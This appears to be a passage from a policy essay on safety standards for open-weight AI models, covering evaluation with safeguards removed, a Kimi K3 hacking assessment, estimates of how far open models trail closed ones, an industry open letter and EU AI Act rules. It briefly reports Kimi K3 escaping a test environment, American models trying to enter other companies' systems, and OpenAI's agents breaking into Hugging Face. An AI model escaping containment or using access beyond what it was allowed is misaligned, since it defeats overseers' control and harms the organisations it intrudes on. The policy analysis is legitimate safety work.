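An open developer can't fix a mistake after release, so the test has to estimate what the worst version that somebody could reasonably make would do. In general terms, it should measure:

- the model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards removed;
- the same abilities after further training and with better tools, on a budget that a plausible attacker might have;
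- the cost of each attempt;
- how much the model adds to what people can already download.

Cost belongs on the list because an attacker with a private copy can keep trying, and no provider can cut off access. In AISI's tests, one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus attempt would pay for about 71 with DeepSeek. Repetition won't help if the model lacks a necessary skill, but a test that gives both models ten attempts will understate the danger of the cheaper one.

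The last measurement prevents pointless refusals. If an equally capable model is already available for download, keeping a second one private protects nobody. The EU code similarly drops its security duties for a model less capable than one whose parameters are public. Used alone, however, this comparison allows danger to build up in small steps. Five successive releases that each raise a success rate by a tenth would take it from 20% to 32%. A standard therefore also needs a fixed upper limit.

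### The case of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 became available through Moonshot's service on 16 July 2026, and the company planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, four days before that deadline, CAISI and Britain's institute published a joint assessment of the model (CAISI, 2026). The timing was better than for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open model that CAISI assessed about three weeks after its release.

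| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for turning known browser flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | not given as a single figure |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If that rate is right, an attacker who made 22 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. However, ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate reliably. The simulated network also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

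The testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers of the American models face. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The table therefore understates how useful Kimi K3 is to an ordinary attacker compared with its closed rivals.

The other concern was containment. According to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, the American research company Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment built by the British institute. Unlike some American models, it didn't try to enter other companies' systems. Frontier Security's founder also criticised Kimi K3's lack of guardrails. That criticism matters less for an open model than for a closed one, because a determined attacker would remove the guardrails anyway. But guardrails still deter casual misuse and protect the customers of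 companies that host the model.

Moonshot was not obliged to respond to the assessment before publishing the weights. A standard could require a developer to wait for such a test and respond to its findings, but only if the developer's own government or an important market adopted the standard.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the gap at the end of 2026 range from about three months to seven.

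| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | general ability, Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking ability, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability, average since January | 4 months |

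*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Raschka keeps counting until a better open model appears, so by 3 December he put the gap at 93 days.

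Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* explains Epoch AI's October figure, which covers only hacking and was published 19 days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both figures can be right, since a model can catch up faster in general ability than in a specialised skill. In May, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in general ability.

How far open models lag also depends on the test and the hardware. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because the training data included published questions. In the Mozilla figures that Tom's Hardware reports, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

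All these estimates compare models the public can use. Laboratories often have stronger models they haven't released, so the gap between open models and the best models in existence is probably longer.

### A standard that binds only the frontier

The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models' hacking risk covers certain closed models but so far no open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

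If a standard covers only the best few models, the same abilities will be available without its protections a few months later. That delay is still useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a closed frontier about six months ahead gives society time to hear warnings and prepare. AISI makes the same point about hacking, but found that the lead had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. A hospital that needs nine months to replace a vulnerable system would not finish in time even with a seven-month lead. A frontier-only standard should therefore require laboratories to pass dangerous test results quickly to governments and defenders, so that they can use the lead to prepare.

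A waiting period could delay a closed model until after an open-weight model of similar ability is public. If a standard had made Anthropic hold back Fable 5.1 for a 90-day review, and Moonshot had kept to its own schedule, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have reached the public 26 days before Fable 5.1, which it matched. The review might still have been worthwhile, but it would not have kept that level of ability from the public for the full 90 days.

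Some commentators think it is already too late to restrict offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Uren (2026) argued this in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Epoch AI gave an example in October, reporting that GLM-5.3 had taken security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

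The harm has so far been smaller than some people feared. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had become an open model in April, because GLM-5.3 later reached that level without a disaster. After a wave of serious software flaws in October, he largely kept to this view but said he was nervous. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone using the Firefox flaw would still have to get a victim to visit a particular website. That is a good reason to measure complete attacks instead of isolated skills. However, a month or two without a disaster is a short trial for models that will stay in circulation for years.

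Rules that covered every model above a fixed level of dangerous ability would at least include the open models that matter. Most open models would probably fall below that level, since Lehane says they compete mainly on cost, control and speed.

### The open letter and its signers

On 24 July, while the US government was considering a ban on Chinese open models, a group of companies published a letter defending open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signers as of 3 August, including Meta, Nvidia, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face. The letter argues that open models lower costs, keep customers from depending on one provider and let many researchers look for faults. It accepts that developers lose control of released weights, but opposes a ban and warns against "premature restrictions".

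The letter supports rigorous evaluation, so it does not reject standards. The difficulty is that it ties protections to "real and demonstrated harms". A government can wait for evidence of harm before acting on a closed model, but with an open model, that evidence may come when thousands of people already have copies.

Many signers have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. OpenAI and Google mainly sell closed models, so their signatures are more surprising. OpenAI signed quietly, according to TechRadar. A day before the letter came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided directly opposing a ban when journalists pressed him, although he said that having more models was good (Fortune, 2026).

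OpenAI has released open models, and its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) defends them on strategic grounds, saying that the country whose models are most widely adopted shapes the standards that others follow. Altman wants standards to help new entrants and open-model companies compete, and Lehane has said that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". A draft standard would satisfy both only if it gave open developers a realistic way to comply.

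Anthropic did not sign. This doesn't prove that it wants restrictions, but four days before the letter one of its founders warned in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and a lawless open one was shrinking. By contrast, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, writing in The Batch, accused sellers of closed models of lobbying harder to hamper open competitors because those competitors had almost caught up. OpenAI and Google did sign, which is some evidence against Ng's claim, though signing a letter commits a company to much less than supporting a particular law does.

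Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, citing his company's use of GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, replied in The Next Web that this is overstated, because hospitals cannot change their methods within a week, as ransomware gangs can. Both points are sound, but they apply to different victims. Hugging Face has engineers who can use an open model during an attack, whereas most hospitals and small companies have to wait for someone else to protect them.

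US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also complained about Chinese open models. He threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that secretly copy American models on an industrial scale, writing that "open source is not open season on American IP". Just Security published a proposal to combine testing and standards for Chinese models with measures to hold back China's developers. Drafters of a standard should keep these aims separate, because Moonshot has some reason to take part in a standard that measures danger but would have none if the standard existed to weaken the company.

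### How the EU treats open models

Under the AI Act, developers of open general-purpose models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. According to the Commission's guidelines, a developer that charges for the model or limits who may use it does not qualify.

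The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models above the European compute threshold. Their developers have the same duties as developers of closed models, including the Act's most serious ones. The code of practice adds some flexibility by listing staged access as a possible safeguard, which includes not publishing the weights at first.

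The rules are weak on changes that other people make to a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3×10^25. Removing safeguards takes far less, so a company that does only that would usually have none of these duties. It could still break other laws, such as those against hacking.

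### The same rules or the same outcome

Drafters can apply the same rules to every developer of a dangerous model. This approach is simple and stops a company from escaping its monitoring duties by publishing the weights. But an open developer cannot monitor every user or withdraw every copy, so the same rules would ban open release above the threshold, even though no one had voted for a ban. Developers in countries that ignored the standard would keep releasing open models and would take customers from developers that obeyed it.

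The alternative is to set a common limit on the danger that remains after all safeguards, and let developers choose how to stay below it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model may succeed at a certain harmful task in no more than 5% of attempts:

| Model | Success without safeguards | Attempts that lasting safeguards stop | Remaining success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 60% | 95% | 3% | passes |
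| Open, equally capable | 60% | none | 60% | fails |
| Open, trained without the dangerous material | 4% | none | 4% | passes |

The third developer can publish its weights because it has removed the ability itself instead of relying on refusals. This approach probably suits biological weapons better than hacking, because dangerous biology makes up a small part of the training text, while hacking depends on ordinary programming skill. The test would also have to check how easily someone could teach the model what its developer left out.

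An outcome rule is hard to apply because nobody can measure the outcome very accurately. The closed developer's 95% depends on attackers not finding a new way round its safeguards, and the open developer's 4% depends on what strangers will do with the model for years. If both estimates are wrong, the closed developer can correct its mistake the next day, but the open developer can't. A cautious assessor would therefore want a wider safety margin for open models, and their developers would complain, with some justice, that this amounted to bringing back the ban.

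The two designs can cover different clauses. Every developer can test its models, protect unreleased weights and record automated research, so identical rules work there. Whoever controls the computers running a model should be responsible for monitoring and withdrawing it, whether that is a host or the developer. The outcome rule would then determine only whether a developer may publish the weights.

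That decision needn't be permanent. A developer whose model fails could sell access through its own service and apply again after six months, when defenders may have fixed the weaknesses that the model could exploit. A small company would need a fast answer, because after six months someone in a country that hasn't adopted the standard may have published an equally capable model.
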